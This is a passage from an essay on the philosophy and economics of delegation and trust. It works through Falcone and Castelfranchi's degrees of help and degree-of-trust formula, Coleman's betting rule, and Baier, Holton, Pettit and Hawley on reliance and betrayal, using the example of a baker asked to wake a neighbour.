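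A delegator can also leave open whether the delegate should act at all. She might give Tom a condition to check, as in "Knock if my kitchen light is off at five", or let him decide what the condition is, as in "Knock if you think you need to".

People often delegate openly because they lack a skill or don't want to deal with the details. They also do it because they usually don't know what the situation will be when the time comes to act, which is the reason Falcone and Castelfranchi emphasise. Ines can't tell at bedtime whether someone will lock the front gate overnight, but Tom will find out when he arrives. So she also leaves him to find the possible ways in and choose one, and she has to trust his judgement as well as his punctuality. They may carry out a plan that neither of them knows in full, since Tom may never learn where she is flying and Ines may never learn how he got past the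 gate.

The delegator must also decide who checks the result. Falcone and Castelfranchi list four possibilities:

- the delegate checks: Tom waits at the door until Ines answers;
- a third person checks: her sister phones at ten past five;
- nobody checks;
- the delegator checks for herself.

The last of these is awkward for someone who is asleep. Ines can check that Tom has woken her only if she is awake, and by then she hardly needs to. She could set the clock for ten past five in case he hasn't, but part of what she wanted from the arrangement was a night without the alarm. Other delegators face a milder version of this problem, since checking takes some of the effort they hoped to save.

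The more the delegator leaves unspecified, and the more decisions and checking she hands over to the delegate, the more autonomy he has and the less certain she can be about what he will do. Falcone and Castelfranchi point out that an intelligent delegate who can solve problems is also less likely to do exactly what the delegator expected.

### More help than she asked for

A delegate who understands the purpose of a request may decide that something else would serve it better. Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish five levels of help, which Tom could give as follows:

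- Literal help: he knocks at five, as she asked.
- Overhelp: he knocks at five and also carries her suitcase downstairs. He does more than she asked without changing her plan.
- Critical help: he finds the gate locked and phones her instead. He gets the result she wanted by changing the action.
- Critical overhelp: he phones her and also clears the snow from the path, so that he both changes the action and goes beyond the request.
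- Hyper-critical help: he hears on the radio that her airport is closed until noon, and lets her sleep. He neither performs the action nor brings about the result, because he is looking after an interest that she had not considered.

The delegator usually welcomes the extra help. The delegate means well, and the delegator has often entitled him to use his initiative. Falcone and Castelfranchi define entitlement as common knowledge between the two that the delegator is committed not to oppose the delegate's actions or be surprised by them. Without this understanding, the delegate's helpfulness can lead to what they call a collaborative conflict.

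Suppose Ines asks Tom to knock at 5.00 and mentions that her taxi comes at 5.20. It snows overnight. Tom is worried about the roads, so he phones the taxi company, moves the booking forward to 4.50, and knocks on her door at 4.30. This is critical overhelp, since he has changed the time of the knock and also rearranged the taxi. But he doesn't know that the taxi is also collecting Marta, who is expecting it at 5.35. It reaches her house half an hour early, the driver sees no lights, and Ines has to choose between waiting in the snow and leaving without Marta.

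Falcone and Castelfranchi would call this a failure of coordination, because Tom knew one part of the plan and changed it without seeing how it connected with the rest. They also describe conflicts over what an action will achieve. Ines might know, for example, that this company puts changed bookings at the back of the queue, so Tom's call would make the taxi later. Other conflicts are about roles. Even if everyone got to the airport on time, Ines could object that a neighbour has no business rearranging her taxi. Falcone and Castelfranchi expect these conflicts to be especially serious in organisations.

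Whether Ines shares responsibility for the phone call depends on how open her request was. If she asked only for a knock, Tom made the call on his own initiative. If she said, "Just make sure I catch that plane," then the call was one way of doing what she asked, and by Norman and Reed's principle she owes Marta some explanation. A narrower request would have protected Marta's place in the taxi, but in heavier snow it might have made both women miss the flight.

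### Whether weak delegation is delegation

An obvious objection to calling the third trip delegation is that Ines gives Tom no task, permission or information. He would do the same if she had moved to another city. If she told her friends that she had delegated her wake-up call to the baker, they would assume that she had spoken to him. Longin and Nguyen accept that a delegator must rely on the other person's action, but deny that this is enough for delegation. They criticise Falcone and Castelfranchi for leaving the communicative part of delegation implicit.

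Falcone and Castelfranchi could reply that the state of mind exists before anyone speaks. They define delegation by the beliefs, goals and commitments of the agents involved, and allow for "unilateral delegation", which exists only in the mind of one of them. At this basic level, the delegate does not need a mind, so Ines could delegate to the timer on a motorised shutter. Their conditions support the reply, because all six conditions for weak delegation reappear among the mutual beliefs of strict delegation. When Tom agrees to knock, Ines keeps the same kinds of goals and preferences as before.

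This shows that the two cases have a common core, but Ines's state of mind differs between them. Her confidence comes from Tom's habits on the third trip and partly from his word on the fourth. Lorini and colleagues' theorems also suggest that Ines intends Tom to act when she delegates actively, but not when she delegates passively. Castelfranchi co-wrote their paper, so even his own later work does not support the claim that the delegator's mind is the same throughout.

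The reply is right that Ines made the same kind of decision on both trips. She had a clock, decided not to use it, and exposed herself to the same loss if Tom failed. But the objection is right about what people owe each other. If the shutter stays down on the third trip, she is not entitled to demand an explanation from Tom, because he never agreed to anything.

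## Trust as a calculated bet and as a set of beliefs

On the fourth trip, Tom has agreed to knock on Ines's door at five, and she has to decide whether to leave her alarm off. Many economists and sociologists think trusting someone means making a decision like this one, which they analyse as a bet. Castelfranchi and Falcone think trust consists mainly of Ines's beliefs about Tom, and that the odds she gives him result from those beliefs.

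The sociologist Diego Gambetta defined trust as a level of subjective probability, meaning the trustor's own estimate of how likely the trustee is to act in a certain way. His explanation, quoted in *Genuine, non-calculative trust with calculative antecedents* (Cohen, 2014), implies that Ines trusts Tom if she thinks the chance that he will help her, or at least not harm her, is high enough for her to consider cooperating with him.

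### When the bet is worth taking

How likely someone must be to honour our trust before we place it in him depends on the stakes. The sociologist Coleman shows this in *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems* with a story about a merchant bank. One Friday afternoon, a Norwegian shipowner telephoned Hambros in London because a shipyard in Amsterdam would not release his ship until it received £200,000. A weekend's delay would cost him at least £20,000. Within minutes, the manager of the bank's Norwegian department had arranged the payment, without a contract or any other paperwork. Hambros could expect more business from the shipowner if he repaid the money, but would lose £200,000 if he didn't.

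In Coleman's analysis, the manager had to consider exactly what a gambler considers. Let *p* be the probability that the trustee keeps the trust, *G* what the trustor gains if he does, and *L* what she loses if he doesn't, both compared with not trusting him at all. Someone who neither likes nor dislikes risk should trust him if *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, or in other words if

*p* / (1 − *p*) > *L* / *G*

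which is the same as saying that *p* must be above *L* / (*L* + *G*). If the shipowner's future business was worth £10,000 to Hambros, then *L*/*G* was 20 and he had to be more than about 95 per cent likely to repay. Suppose that Ines, compared with staying at home, will be €100 better off if she catches her flight and €300 worse off if she oversleeps, because she cannot get her money back. The ratio is then 3, and Tom must be more than 75 per cent likely to wake her.

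This rule explains why Ines can trust Tom with her wake-up call but refuse to lend him her savings without thinking less of him, because the stakes can change while *p* stays the same. It also explains why people make enquiries before they trust. If Ines thinks Tom is 80 per cent likely to knock, she should accept the bet, but she has a one in five chance of losing €300, so finding out beforehand whether he will knock is worth up to €60 to her. If she were 99 per cent sure, it would be worth only €3. According to Coleman, trustors look for information to move their estimate as far as possible from the point where the decision could go either way.

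When they cannot get this information themselves, they may turn to someone who has it. In another of Coleman's examples, a farmer's hay baler breaks with rain on the way. A neighbour fetches a second farmer, who has never met the first but bales the whole field for the price of the fuel. The second farmer gives up an afternoon on the neighbour's judgement, for the chance of getting help when he needs it. He drives the baler himself, which makes him less likely to lose the machine too. The neighbour loses credibility as an adviser if he is wrong about the first farmer. Hambros took a bigger risk as an intermediary, because it guaranteed the money to the Amsterdam bank that paid the shipyard.

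Some definitions restrict trust to especially risky bets. The psychologist Morton Deutsch required the possible loss to be greater than the possible gain. Under Coleman's rule, such a bet is worth taking only if *p* is above one half. Castelfranchi and Falcone reject Deutsch's restriction and note that Coleman did too. Greater risk calls for more trust, but people also need some trust for everyday decisions in which they have little to lose.

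### Where the probability comes from

Ines can use Coleman's rule to decide what to do once she has a value for *p*, but the rule does not explain what makes Tom likely to knock. This matters most when the trustee would profit from letting the trustor down. Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik (2019), in *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems*, use a standard example. Alice has $10 and Bob has $5. If Alice gives Bob her money, he can turn the $15 into $40, and he then chooses between splitting it equally and keeping it all. Alice gains $10 if he shares and loses $10 if he doesn't, so she should invest if she thinks he is more than 50 per cent likely to share. But if Bob cares only about money and will never deal with her again, he will keep everything. Alice should therefore keep her $10, although both would do better if she invested and he shared. Huang and colleagues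 add that experiments have not confirmed this prediction.

The political scientist Russell Hardin explained the probability through the trustee's interests. On his "encapsulated interest" account, one person trusts another because she thinks he has his own reasons to take her interests seriously, typically because he wants their relationship to continue. If Bob hopes that Alice will invest again next month, sharing the $40 may be his best way to make money. Tom may knock because he likes having Ines as a neighbour and wants her to keep buying his bread.

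On Hardin's account, trust requires more than interests that happen to coincide. On the third trip, Tom raises the shutter at five for the sake of his early customers. This suits Ines, but her interests play no part in his reasons. She may be almost certain that the shutter will go up, and that could be enough for trust on Gambetta's account but not on Hardin's, where it also matters why *p* is high.

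### Whether the word "trust" adds anything

The economist Williamson (1993), in *Calculativeness, Trust, and Economic Organization*, concluded that if a banker lends money because the expected gain justifies the risk, we add nothing by saying that he also trusted the borrower. Cohen reports that Williamson thought the Hambros loan was fully explained by what the bank knew about the shipowner and the business it hoped to get from him, so that "invoking trust merely muddies the waters". The word could also mislead people into thinking that the loan involved something warmer than calculation. Williamson reserved the word for close personal relationships, in which people do not monitor each other, are inclined to forgive, and do not weigh up each transaction separately.

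His argument is hard to resist if probabilities work as economists assume. According to Furlong's *The Conceptualization of 'Trust' in Economic Thought*, the economic conception of trust assumes that people can attach a probability to any future event and that these probabilities capture every belief relevant to a decision. On this assumption, once Ines has estimated how likely Tom is to act as she hopes, nothing else she thinks about him can affect what she should do.

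Williamson's objection still applies when people trust on instinct. Cohen separates what trust is from why someone trusts in a particular case. If the Hambros manager had no financial information and relied on instinct, Coleman's definition would still count his decision as a bet, only one made for a less calculated reason. The objection therefore applies to any definition that equates trust with expecting a good outcome or being willing to take a risk, whether the expectation comes from financial analysis or affection.

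Castelfranchi and Falcone agree with Williamson that we could do without the word "trust" if it meant only subjective probability. But they think that trust concerns a person, while risk concerns an outcome. They use another of Coleman's cases, in which a schoolgirl lets a boy she hardly knows walk her home through a wood, and he sexually assaults her. Williamson thought she had either miscalculated the risk or failed to think of a polite refusal in time. Castelfranchi and Falcone imagine an anxious father whose son goes to the same school as the boy. He would ask his son what the boy is like, how his parents brought him up and whether he has any morals, not how probable an assault is. A theory that begins with the probability cannot explain why the father needs to know these things but not whether the boy has artistic talent or what colour his car is.

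The father has to draw on some idea of how character leads to behaviour, which Castelfranchi and Falcone want a theory of trust to describe. An economist could answer that character is relevant because it is correlated with behaviour, and that a good statistician would find the correlation, but the father has no record of similar walks from which to work it out.

### Seven beliefs about Tom

They list seven beliefs that characterise trust in someone who has a mind. On the fourth trip, Ines would have the following beliefs:

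- Competence: Tom is able to wake her by knocking.
- Disposition: he will actually do it.
- Dependence: she depends on him for this, at least weakly.
- Fulfilment: she will be awake at five, thanks to him.
- Willingness: he has decided to knock and intends to do it.
- Persistence: he will not change his mind when he feels how cold it is outside.
- Self-confidence: he knows that he can do it.

These beliefs overlap. In a person, disposition amounts to willingness and persistence, whereas a timer can be disposed to raise a shutter without intending anything. Castelfranchi and Falcone include self-confidence because, they remark, it is difficult to trust someone who does not trust himself. This seems too strong as a general requirement. Tom might worry every night about oversleeping but never do it, and Ines could know both facts. His doubts would matter if they made him less likely to agree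 or to try, but the beliefs about willingness and persistence already cover that.

Ines can form these beliefs without having tested Tom before. She can learn from watching him with other people, from his reputation, from what he tells her, or by reasoning that a man who bakes for a living must be good at getting up early. Castelfranchi and Falcone argue against theories in which trust grows only through repeated dealings, with each success or failure raising or lowering a number.

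Her beliefs also show what kind of doubt she has. Suppose Ines would give the same 50 per cent chance to a new neighbour she has never spoken to and to an old one who has lied to her twice. She lacks information about the new neighbour and could get some by asking around. She distrusts the old one, and more stories about his lies would hardly help her. Castelfranchi and Falcone insist that distrust is a negative judgement about a person, not just a pessimistic estimate.

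### Equal odds, different precautions

Castelfranchi and Falcone divide the grounds for expecting success into two parts. Internal trust is trust in Tom's abilities and motives. External trust concerns his circumstances, such as whether he will have the opportunity to act and whether anything will get in his way.

Suppose Ines could ask either Tom or his apprentice to wake her. Tom is 98 per cent likely to turn up and do his part, but there is an 18 per cent chance that the front gate will be locked. The apprentice lives in her building and has a 98 per cent chance of a clear way to her door, but he is only 82 per cent likely to get out of bed. Each has about an 80 per cent chance of waking her, so that figure alone gives her no reason to treat them differently.

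But Tom needs a key to the gate, which would raise his chance of success from 80 to 98 per cent. Being awake at five is worth €400 more to Ines than oversleeping, so giving him the key is worth about €71 to her. It would be worth only about €7 to give the key to the apprentice, who instead needs a reminder the evening before or the promise of a good breakfast. In Castelfranchi and Falcone's terms, safeguards and better infrastructure deal with problems like the locked gate, while unreliable people need work on their motives, skills or confidence. They point out that someone who knew only the probability of success could do nothing but hope for luck.

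This is a strong argument against reducing trust to a single number, because that number leaves out something Ines needs to know, but it is a weaker argument against using probabilities at all. An economist could include the missing information by estimating how likely Tom is to wake Ines with the key and without it, and doing the same for the apprentice. She would arrive at the same advice, but to make these estimates she has to separate the gate from the person, which is what Castelfranchi and Falcone recommend.

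They also claim that two people facing the same overall odds may reasonably decide differently even if no precautions are available. Someone might accept a 20 per cent risk of a locked gate but refuse a 20 per cent risk of an apprentice who can't be bothered. On Coleman's rule this makes no sense if the losses are the same, but they may not be. Being let down by a person may hurt in a way that a locked gate does not, and researchers have tested this possibility in experiments on betrayal. If it does, an economist could add the hurt to *L*, but she would then need to know which kind of failure Ines was risking.

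### Evaluating, deciding and acting

Castelfranchi and Falcone divide trusting into three steps. Ines evaluates Tom and his circumstances, decides to leave the job to him, and acts on her decision by going to sleep without setting the clock. The evaluation, which Castelfranchi and Falcone call core trust, comes in degrees, while the decision is all or nothing.

Much of the disagreement about what trust is comes from using the word for different steps. Gambetta defines trust as a level of probability, which belongs to the evaluation. Coleman insists that placing trust is an action with consequences and more than an expression of confidence, so his account describes the step in which Ines turns out the light.

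In a 2002 paper, Castelfranchi and Falcone use "reliance" for the decision, which places it after core trust, whereas reliance in the broad sense needs no evaluation. The sequence of evaluation, decision and act describes how someone comes to delegate deliberately, and is not an ordering of reliance, counting on, delegation and trust.

Separating the steps makes it easier to see where trust has gone wrong. Castelfranchi and Falcone describe two kinds of overconfidence. Ines may think better of Tom than the evidence warrants, or she may judge him correctly and still accept too much risk. They add a case that looks like excessive trust but comes from caution, in which someone collects more evidence about the trustee than the decision requires. If Ines spends a week interviewing Tom's last three employers before asking him for a knock, she will have excellent grounds for trusting him, but she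 didn't need that much evidence. In their view, she should stop when more evidence wouldn't improve the decision enough to justify collecting it.

Too little confidence is also harmful. People who cannot bring themselves to trust others miss good partners, spend their time checking, and give instructions so detailed that the trustee cannot use his own knowledge.

### Working out the degree of trust

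Castelfranchi and Falcone turn these beliefs into a number, which they call the degree of trust. For the task τ of waking Ines by knocking, it is

DoT = opportunity × ability × (intention × persistence)

The factors measure how strongly she believes that Tom will have the chance to knock, that he is able to, that he intends to, and that he will stick to his intention. The part in brackets represents her belief that he will do it. Because the formula multiplies the factors, a very low value for one makes the degree of trust low, however high the others are. If she strongly doubts that Tom can get through the gate, her degree of trust will be low even if she is sure he intends to knock.

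Suppose Ines's values are 0.95 for opportunity, 0.98 for ability, 0.90 for intention and 0.95 for persistence. Then

0.95 × 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.80

Intention has the lowest value, so it is probably the best place for her to start improving her chances. For example, she could tell Tom how much the trip matters to her. In the formula, internal and external trust can also compensate for each other. To reach a total of 0.75, the other factors together must come to about 0.79 when opportunity is 0.95, but about 0.94 when it is 0.80.

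Her degree of trust is above 0.75, the threshold for a gain of €100 and a loss of €300. On average, trusting Tom will leave her about €18 better off than staying at home, so the bet is acceptable.

But she could also use her old alarm clock. If it works 90 per cent of the time, using it will leave her €60 better off on average. So although she trusts Tom enough to rely on him, she should set the clock unless she would pay more than about €42 to avoid hearing it. This is why Castelfranchi and Falcone say that the full calculation must include other possible delegations and actions.

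Coleman's rule gives the same answer if she measures gains and losses relative to the clock's average value of €60. Tom then offers a gain of €40 if he knocks and a loss of €360 if he doesn't. The ratio of loss to gain is 9, so he would have to be more than 90 per cent reliable. Someone who applies the rule without considering what they would otherwise do can easily get the wrong threshold.

Castelfranchi and Falcone also allow for a limit of "acceptable damage". If the possible loss from an option exceeds this limit, the trustor rejects it, even if failure is very unlikely and the reward is large. If Ines will not risk losing more than €250, she cannot leave the job of waking her to Tom or to the clock, because oversleeping would cost her €300 in either case. She would have to stay at home or reduce the possible loss, for example by buying a refundable ticket.

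The comparison between the degree of trust and the threshold also assumes that the four values are probabilities. Castelfranchi and Falcone, however, define them as degrees of credibility, which combine how probable something is with how much the trustor trusts her own belief about it. For example, after watching Tom keep 90 promises out of 100, Ines has good grounds to estimate his chance of success at 0.90. She might choose the same figure for a stranger with an honest face but have little confidence in it. If she then lowers the stranger's value because she has little evidence, the result is no longer her estimate of his chance of success, and Coleman's threshold does not strictly apply to it.

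### Whether the factors are independent

Castelfranchi and Falcone assume that the four factors are independent, which would allow Ines to multiply them like the chances of separate coin tosses. Yet the same paper describes how they interact. Trusting Tom's abilities includes trusting him to notice obstacles and deal with them, so a resourceful Tom has more opportunities. If he found the gate locked, he could ring a downstairs neighbour's bell. Snow might both block the path and tempt him to stay by the oven, lowering opportunity and persistence on the same mornings.

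If Ines's four values are the probabilities that each condition holds, she can accept the bet without knowing how the factors interact. If the failures never coincide, their probabilities of 5, 2, 10 and 5 per cent add up to 22 per cent, and Tom succeeds 78 per cent of the time. If they coincide as much as they can, the other failures happen only on mornings when he doesn't intend to come anyway, and he succeeds 90 per cent of the time. The correct figure lies between these two, so it is above 75 per cent and at best equal to the clock's.

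With lower values, the assumption can determine her decision. If all four factors are 0.8, their product is about 0.41, and she should turn Tom down. But the true probability could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. If it is 0.8, he is an acceptable bet, and she would have rejected him only because the product counted the same bad mornings several times.

Ines can still multiply the factors if she estimates each one on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. For instance, she can ask how likely Tom is to persist if he intends to come, is able to and faces no obstacles. The product is then correct whether or not the factors are independent. This also seems the most natural way to understand persistence, since nobody can persist in an intention he never had. But the estimates are harder to make, and she can no longer simply combine Tom's general reliability, as judged on one occasion, with tonight's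 weather.

### Logics of trust

Several researchers have put the theory into formal logic, which requires them to state exactly how the beliefs combine. *A non-reductionist Approach to Trust* (Castelfranchi, Falcone and Lorini, 2009) uses a modal logic, which has operators for expressions such as "believes that". This logic distinguishes what someone is certain of from what she only finds plausible, and the paper uses it to define trust through beliefs about opportunity, ability and willingness. The paper also defines comparative trust, which would be useful if Ines felt surer of Tom than of his apprentice but could not assign a number to her trust in either.

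According to Huang and colleagues, earlier modal logics of this theory were not quantitative and were not designed for automatic checking. Their logic adds probabilities and time. They model the agents as players in a game with chance events, give each player goals and intentions, and define competence, disposition and dependence through the players' beliefs. They leave out the belief in fulfilment. The logic can express, for example, that Alice will eventually trust Bob with at least a certain probability to behave in a way that gets a task done.

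This expressive power makes statements in the logic harder to check, because what an agent believes and wants can depend on everything that has happened so far, so the number of situations to check is infinite. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide in general whether a statement in their logic is true of a given system, though they identify restricted versions for which such an algorithm exists. These logics make the theory more precise, but a proof that Alice trusts Bob under certain definitions does not show that the definitions capture trust.

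### Betting on someone and relying on his word

Cohen doubts that any list of expectations can capture trust. He accepts Williamson's view that trust and calculation are different, but rejects the conclusion that trust has no place in commerce. He defines trusting someone to do something as relying on their commitment to do it. The commitment can be explicit, like a friend's promise to collect the children from school, or implicit in a role, as when a taxi driver accepts a passenger.

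Suppose Ines disregards Tom's promise and leaves her alarm off because she thinks he won't risk losing a good customer. Cohen would call this a bet. If she leaves it off because Tom gave his word, she trusts him. An observer couldn't tell the difference, since she leaves the alarm off either way. On Cohen's account, she can still trust Tom if she first calculated that accepting his word was worth her while. So the Hambros manager could have weighed up the profits and still trusted the shipowner, if he then relied on the man's commitment to repay.

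This definition excludes the third trip, when Tom had made no commitment. It also makes trust incompatible with relying on a contract or a penalty. If Tom agrees to pay Ines €300 whenever he fails to knock, then to the extent that she depends on the penalty to get him out of bed, Cohen would say she does not trust him. Castelfranchi and Falcone, however, regard confidence in contracts and surveillance as another facet of trust, and they object to the idea that such safeguards replace trust where it is missing.

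Castelfranchi and Falcone can fit Tom's promise into their formula as evidence that he intends to knock and will persist. Suppose the promise raises Ines's degree of trust in the knock to 0.80, and on another morning she gives the shutter the same figure. The two bets are then equally good by Coleman's rule. But Tom owes her the knock and not the shutter, and the formula does not represent that difference.

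## Trust as reliance that can be betrayed

Many philosophers think that to trust someone is to rely on him in a way that he can betray. They think the word "trust" exists to distinguish the knock, which Tom owes Ines, from the shutter, which he does not owe her. They disagree about what must be added to reliance to make betrayal possible.

The modern debate started with Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). Her best-known example is Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed with him, but he would not have let them down, let alone betrayed them. Pettit's *Trust, Reliance and the Internet* (2004) makes the same point about the washerwomen of Königsberg, who relied on Kant to take his afternoon walk at the same time each day but could hardly claim to have been treating him as trustworthy.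 On the third trip, Ines uses Tom much as these people used Kant.

Trust can also disappear while reliance continues. Baier imagines that someone has deliberately poisoned food in the local shop. Customers may have to keep buying there, and they may rely on the new security guards to frighten poisoners away, but they no longer trust the people around them.

On Baier's view, a person can trust someone without being aware of it. A passenger who dozes off on a train trusts the strangers near her not to take advantage, even if she has never thought about it. So a person can trust someone without counting on him, in the sense of consciously basing a plan on what he will do. Baier also allows for trust that the trusted person does not know about or does not want.

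### The betrayal test

Under the betrayal test, reliance counts as trust if it could be fitting to feel betrayed when the other fails, and as mere reliance if only disappointment would be fitting. People's actual feelings don't determine which it is, since someone can feel betrayed by an alarm clock.

Someone we trust can fail us without betraying us. Suppose Tom promises to knock but collapses with a fever in the night. Ines trusted him and he failed, but he did not betray her. The test should therefore be whether a failure could have been a betrayal if he had been at fault. Tom could also betray Ines without failing to wake her. Suppose he decides to let her oversleep as a joke, then trips on the landing and wakes her by accident. She catches her flight, but she would have good reason to feel betrayed if she found out.

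The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry discusses a harder case, called therapeutic trust. Parents leave their teenagers in charge of the house, knowing the teenagers may well abuse the privilege but hoping the experience will make them more responsible. If the teenagers throw a party, the parents are probably disappointed rather than betrayed, since they half expected it. A defender of the test could say that the parents are only acting as if they trusted their children. That seems right if the parents expect the party, but less so if they have explained what they are risking and got a promise in return.

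Even where the test sorts cases correctly, it does not explain why betrayal is possible in some of them and not in others.

### Relying on someone's goodwill

Baier's explanation is that a person who trusts relies on the other's goodwill towards her. Kant's neighbours relied on his habits, a blackmailer relies on his victim's fear, and a comedian relies on the audience's reactions, but none of them depends on goodwill. Anyone who does depend on another's goodwill can suffer when it runs out. As a first approximation, Baier defines trust as accepting that one is vulnerable to another's ill will, or lack of goodwill, without expecting either.

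Baier models trusting on entrusting, so a full description has the three-term form "A trusts B with C", where C is something A cares about. B usually has some discretion over how to look after C. This lets her explain how a well-meaning person can still be untrustworthy. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has taken over more than the parents left to her, however kind her intentions. Tom did something similar when he rearranged the taxi.

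Motives can matter to trust even when the other person behaves well. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this with a case aimed at Russell Hardin's encapsulated-interest account. An employer treats the women who work for him well because he wants to keep them, and he wants to keep them so that he can daydream about having sex with them. His interest in continuing the relationship leads him to look after most of their interests. If the women knew his motive, they would not call him trustworthy, even though he reliably treats them well.

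Karen Jones developed Baier's idea in *Trust as an Affective Attitude* (1996). For her, trust is optimism about the other's goodwill and competence, together with an expectation that he will be favourably moved by the thought that we are counting on him. This optimism is a feeling and need not include a belief that he will do what we are counting on him to do. It also "restricts the inferences we will make" about what someone is likely to do (quoted in an earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry). If Tom is two minutes late, a trusting Ines thinks of ice on the stairs, while a suspicious one thinks he has gone back to bed. Her trust can therefore keep her from noticing that it is misplaced.

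The philosopher Richard Holton raised the best-known objection, about a confidence trickster. The trickster's plan works only if his victim is kind, so he relies on her goodwill. But he does not trust her, and she betrays nobody by refusing him money. Jones's extra expectation does not rule him out as someone who trusts, because he also hopes that she will be moved by the thought that he is counting on her.

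Zac Cogley replied in 2012 that someone who trusts believes that the other party owes her goodwill. The trickster knows that his victim owes him nothing, so he doesn't count as trusting the victim. This handles the trickster case, but obligation now explains much of what goodwill was supposed to explain.

Goodwill is also hard to define. Defining it as friendly feeling is too narrow, because we trust many people who have none for us, such as strangers who give us directions. A broader definition that also covers conscientiousness and general decency may include almost any respectable motive, including some that are not directed at us. Jones came to think the broad version was a "meaningless catchall" and gave up the goodwill account.

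### The participant stance

Holton's own proposal in *Deciding to Trust, Coming to Believe* (1994) draws on P. F. Strawson's distinction between treating a person as something to predict and manage and dealing with him as a participant in a relationship, someone we may resent, thank or forgive. Trust, for Holton, is reliance from this participant stance, and it requires no particular motive in the trustee. Ines trusts Tom to knock if she plans on his knocking and is ready to feel betrayed if he doesn't. The confidence trickster lacks this readiness. Because planning on something does not require believing it will happen, Holton thinks people can sometimes decide to trust before they believe the other person will come through.

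An example from Katherine Hawley, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, creates a difficulty for Holton's account. Hawley's colleague misjudges quantities and always brings too much lunch to work, and she eats what he leaves. She relies on him but does not trust him, because he has never committed to feeding her. If someone in her position felt betrayed on the day he finished his sandwiches, she would have relied on him and taken the participant stance, so Holton's account seems to imply that she trusted him.

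Holton could accept this and reply that people can trust when they shouldn't, just as they can fear harmless spiders, and that the hungry colleague has made that sort of mistake. This is a good reply if the aim is to describe the trustor's state of mind. But the betrayal test is about when a sense of betrayal is fitting, and to call the colleague's trust a mistake, Holton needs a standard that the participant stance does not provide.

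### Wanting to be thought well of

Pettit looks at what the act of trusting does to the person trusted. In his terms, to rely on someone is to act on a confident belief, clearly above 50 per cent, about what he will do. Trust is a special kind of reliance that meets two more conditions:

- the trustee knows that the trustor is relying on him, and she has not left this to chance;
- she expects that showing her reliance will give him an extra reason to do what she is relying on him to do.

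It may do so because he is loyal, kind, or far-sighted enough to value future cooperation. More distinctively, Pettit suggests that it can work on people with none of these virtues, because nearly everyone wants others to think well of them. By relying on Tom, Ines shows more credibly than she could by saying so that she thinks he is not the sort of person to let her down. If he stays in bed, he loses her good opinion, and perhaps that of any neighbours who were listening.

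Pettit compares this to a bootstraps operation. On the earlier figures, Ines should take the bet only if Tom is more than 75 per cent likely to wake her. Suppose he is 70 per cent likely to wake her if she asks casually, but 80 per cent likely if she tells him that she has put her alarm away and is trusting him. She makes the bet acceptable by showing him that she is taking it, which raises the likelihood above 75 per cent.

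The mechanism could undermine itself, because if everyone knows that people display trust to exploit this desire, being trusted is no compliment and there is no good opinion to lose. Pettit replies that people have a deep tendency to explain what others do by their character, even when the situation explains it just as well, which psychologists call the fundamental attribution error. So Tom, and anyone watching, will tend to suppose that Ines chose him because he is trustworthy, and that he knocked for the same reason. If Pettit is right, the mechanism works only as long as people keep misreading one another.

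Pettit concluded that strangers who met only online could rely on one another but could not rationally trust one another. They could not read each other's faces, see who else vouched for the other person, or keep a record of someone who could change his address at will. Without grounds for a good opinion of each other, they could not convincingly express one. He allowed that technology might change this. A seller with a verified name and ten years of reviews already has something close to a record.

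Another of Hawley's cases fits Pettit's account badly. Your daughter's friend has promised her a lift home from a party. You rely on that promise and drink several glasses of wine, so you can no longer fetch your daughter yourself. Hawley says you trust the friend to keep her promise, and most people would probably agree. But the friend may not know that you are relying on her, in which case Pettit's first condition fails.

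He says that he does not want to dictate how the word "trust" is used and is interested in one phenomenon that it covers, so the case does not count against his account on those terms. But it suggests that he has described how trust can influence people rather than what all cases of trust have in common.

### Believing in a commitment

Hawley's *Trust, Distrust and Commitment* (2014) starts from distrust, which most writers had treated as an afterthought. Distrusting someone takes more than not relying on them, since we don't distrust strangers just because we don't rely on them to buy us champagne. Adding a low opinion of the other person's motives towards us is still not enough. Tallant's *Trusting What Ought to Happen* (2022) recounts Hawley's example of an honourable enemy who campaigns to have Hawley imprisoned for crimes Hawley did not commit. Hawley cannot rely on this woman for help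 and knows that the woman bears her ill will, but need not distrust her, because the woman is honest and open about what she is doing. Hawley used the case against Hardin, and it seems to count equally against an account of distrust based on missing goodwill.

She proposed a pair of definitions instead:

- A person trusts someone to do a thing when she believes that he is committed to it and relies on him to honour the commitment.
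- A person distrusts someone to do a thing when she believes that he is committed to it but does not rely on him to follow through.

Kant had no commitment to his neighbours to keep his hours, so they could neither trust nor distrust him to do so. The man with the large lunches has no commitment to Hawley either. But if they regularly enjoy eating together, and he describes what he will bring tomorrow and she says she is looking forward to it, she can fairly expect an apology if he turns up with nothing. Commitments in Hawley's sense may be implicit, trivial or even unwelcome, and they may come with a role. In an example from the University of St Andrews, a best friend has never said he will support you in a crisis. You could still rightly feel betrayed if he stayed away.

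Tallant has collected counterexamples to Hawley's definition of trust. In one, a detective named Alice is watching a crime boss, Jones, and learns that he has blackmailed a man named Smith into agreeing to rob a shop. She plans a sting around the robbery, but Smith refuses at the last minute and the sting fails. Alice believed that Smith had a commitment to the robbery and relied on him to meet it, so by Hawley's definition she trusted him. Yet she could not fairly feel betrayed by Smith, who had never heard of her.

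Smith made his commitment to someone else, but the daughter's friend also made her promise to someone else, so Hawley's supporters need another way to distinguish the two cases. They could say that you have some standing to demand that the friend get your daughter home, whereas Alice has no standing to demand a robbery. This amendment would be reasonable, but it would complicate the account, since we would then need to know who may hold a person to a commitment as well as whether he has one.

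Another of Tallant's examples does less damage to Hawley's account than it seems to. Elizabeth has ordered food for an important work dinner. She learns, too late to change her plans, that the caterers are sincere but incompetent, and she is now sure that the food won't arrive in time. Tallant says that she still relies on them and still believes in their commitment, so Hawley must say that she still trusts them. But Hawley adopts Holton's account of reliance, which says that you can't rely on someone to do something while believing outright that they won't. In that sense, Elizabeth stopped relying on the caterers when she learned the news, and now only hopes that they will deliver on time.

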